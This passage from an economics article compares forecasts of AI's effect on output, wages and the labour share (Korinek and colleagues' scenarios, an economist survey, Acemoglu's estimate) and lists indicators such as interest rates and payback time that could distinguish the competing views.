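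Research adds surprisingly little to output in the model. The research budget is a fixed proportion of GDP on top of a slow trend, so a 32 percent rise in GDP pays for 32 percent more research, which raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. The model leaves out the possibility that better ideas improve AI, so it can't produce the explosive growth that Korinek found in his work with Davidson and colleagues. It also omits advances in robots, which is the main reason it stops in 2030.

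Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that accompanies the paper, lists criticisms from economists who read an early draft. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data. More than one economist said the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

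### When capital is harder to expand

The results depend heavily on how much more capital people supply when its return rises. If the yearly return rises by one percentage point, the capital stock grows by about 26 percent in the main version and about 9 percent in a less flexible one.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Capital hard to expand | Main version | Capital expands freely |
|---|---|---|---|
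| GDP, compared with no AI | +21% | +32% | +43% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | −9% | +10% | +30% |
| Yearly return on capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Labour's share of income | 41% | 45% | 49% |

Firms that automate a task pay for machines instead of a worker. If builders can't supply enough machines, the owners of existing ones can charge more, and this extra cost comes out of wages. If capital is this hard to expand, the average wage falls by 1.6 percent even in the substantial scenario. Workers therefore have a strong interest in the economy building chips and power stations quickly, even though the chips compete with them.

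Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital is fairly flexible because most of what AI needs is computing equipment, which companies finance in a world market and build in a year or two. Current shortages suggest that this assumption may be optimistic. Carollo and colleagues find that the prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs have climbed, and Liberty Street Economics reports that buyers of consumer electronics are already paying more as a result.

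### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports the full results of a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey covered economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The economists came from leading departments, major AI conferences and the pool of economists who publish on AI.

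Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In each case, an ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4 percent.

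The median growth forecast in every group was nevertheless only 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in official and private forecasts. Even if progress is rapid, economists expect annual growth of just 3.5 percent by 2050, a rate with plenty of precedents. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent, which would be a large social change.

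Respondents disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Many economists would still forecast slow growth even if such AI arrived, which is evidence against the common view that they do so only because they underestimate AI. Karger and colleagues had told respondents that regulation, social norms and difficulties with integration could delay the use of AI, and many economists gave similar reasons for their forecasts.

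The way the question is asked may also affect the forecast. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran the answers through their model rather than asking for a growth forecast, and the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. When the other survey asked the public for a forecast directly, the answer was 2.5 percent. Either people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or they doubt that the economy will respond to AI as the model predicts.

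### Comparing the forecasts

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate was the standard sceptical figure for several years. As Karger and colleagues summarise it, AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7 percent over ten years. Korinek and colleagues use the same basic method, multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the saving on that work, and even their modest scenario reaches 0.7 percent by 2030.

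Acemoglu's estimate was low because he judged that most tasks AI could affect had little value or were too hard for it to do reliably. AI has since become far more reliable at office tasks, so his estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

| Forecast | What it assumes about automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI profitably takes on few tasks in the near term | 0.07 points more productivity growth a year |
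| Modest scenario | 4% of work by 2030, half of it automated | 2.4% growth in 2030 |
| Economists, overall | A mixture of slow, moderate and rapid progress | 2.5% growth |
| Economists, rapid progress | AI can do most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, but firms may not use it | 3.5% growth by 2050 |
| Substantial scenario | 12% of work by 2030, three-quarters of it automated | 5.4% growth in 2030 |
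| Extreme scenario | 30% of work by 2030, nearly all of it automated | 15.4% growth in 2030 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can do most or all tasks in the economy | About even odds of 30% growth by 2100 |

In the survey's rapid case, AI can do more than in Anthropic's extreme scenario, which includes no robots, yet the economists expect less than a quarter as much growth. Anthropic's scenarios specify how much work AI actually does, while the survey specifies only what AI could do. Much of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about adoption, and the rest from disagreement over whether the economy can grow that fast even when firms do adopt AI.

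Moll, who expects physical work, demand and slow adoption to hold growth back, has bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent a year through 2033. He could lose, since output per worker grows slightly faster than that by 2030 in the extreme scenario. But he could win even if he is largely wrong, because growth of 12 percent a year would be unlike anything in American history and still fall below the threshold. The bet therefore tests the most dramatic forecasts for the next seven years but is little help in judging the others.

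### Observations that would separate the positions

Growth itself will be a late signal. Five other measures could separate the positions earlier, although each position allows for a range of paths.

| What to watch | Copies start a new era | Unautomated tasks keep growth gradual | Compute becomes the scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Falls quickly once copies can do most jobs | Stays fairly steady or drifts down | Falls towards zero, probably over many decades |
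| Long-term interest rates after inflation | Rise above 20% | Rise by a point or so | Rise with the growth of compute |
| Investment as a share of output | Could approach half | Rises modestly, then levels off | Depends on who builds the compute, with chips and power taking most of it |
| Prices of services that people still provide | Rise, then fall sharply as machines take over | Keep rising compared with other prices | Rise until compute can do the work, then follow its cost |
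| Time for machine labour to repay its cost | Under a year, and shortening | Lengthens as AI fills the tasks it can do | Stays short even as compute grows |

The American labour share fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This figure covers only nonfarm businesses, so it is not comparable with the 60 percent in Anthropic's model. A record low is compatible with all three positions, because the share was already falling before generative AI. The speed of the fall is more informative, because in the substantial scenario the share falls about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

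Interest rates are useful because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. Under the preferences Restrepo assumes, the interest rate after inflation equals the growth rate of consumption per person plus 2 percentage points. Growth of 2.5 percent implies a rate of 4.5 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 32 percent. The formula is crude, so a large change in rates would be more informative than their level. Long-term rates should also move before growth does if investors see it coming. Korinek and colleagues leave this link out of their model and acknowledge that it could raise the return on capital substantially. However, a rise in rates does not signal a new growth era if the Federal Reserve is raising them to control inflation, which was 3.8 percent in October.

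So far, investment has shifted towards data centres more than it has grown overall. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Furman finds that all other private investment has meanwhile fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the AI buildout will average 3.63 percent of GDP from 2025 to 2032, more than the railway or telecommunications booms. That would still be far below the half of output that Binder's fast-growing economy reinvests.

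Pay is probably the best early sign for services. In the extreme scenario, AI ends up raising the ratio of wages outside cognitive work to wages within it by about 50 percent. Such a rise would fit both gradual automation and Restrepo's model, in which wages can climb until machines learn to do the remaining jobs. The data centre boom could also account for part of it.

The most direct test of the case for a new era is how long machine labour takes to repay its cost. At an ordinary saving rate, 30 percent growth would require payback in about seven months. Current figures are far from that, with one year of data centre spending equal to about eight years of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue at today's rate. This comparison overstates the payback time in some ways, since other companies also earn money from these data centres, many of the chips are not yet running, and customers may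 gain more than they pay. But it also leaves out running costs, which would make payback slower. If revenue kept growing much faster than spending on chips, the payback time would shorten quickly. If the payback time lengthened while AI kept improving, that would suggest that AI copies were running out of valuable work.
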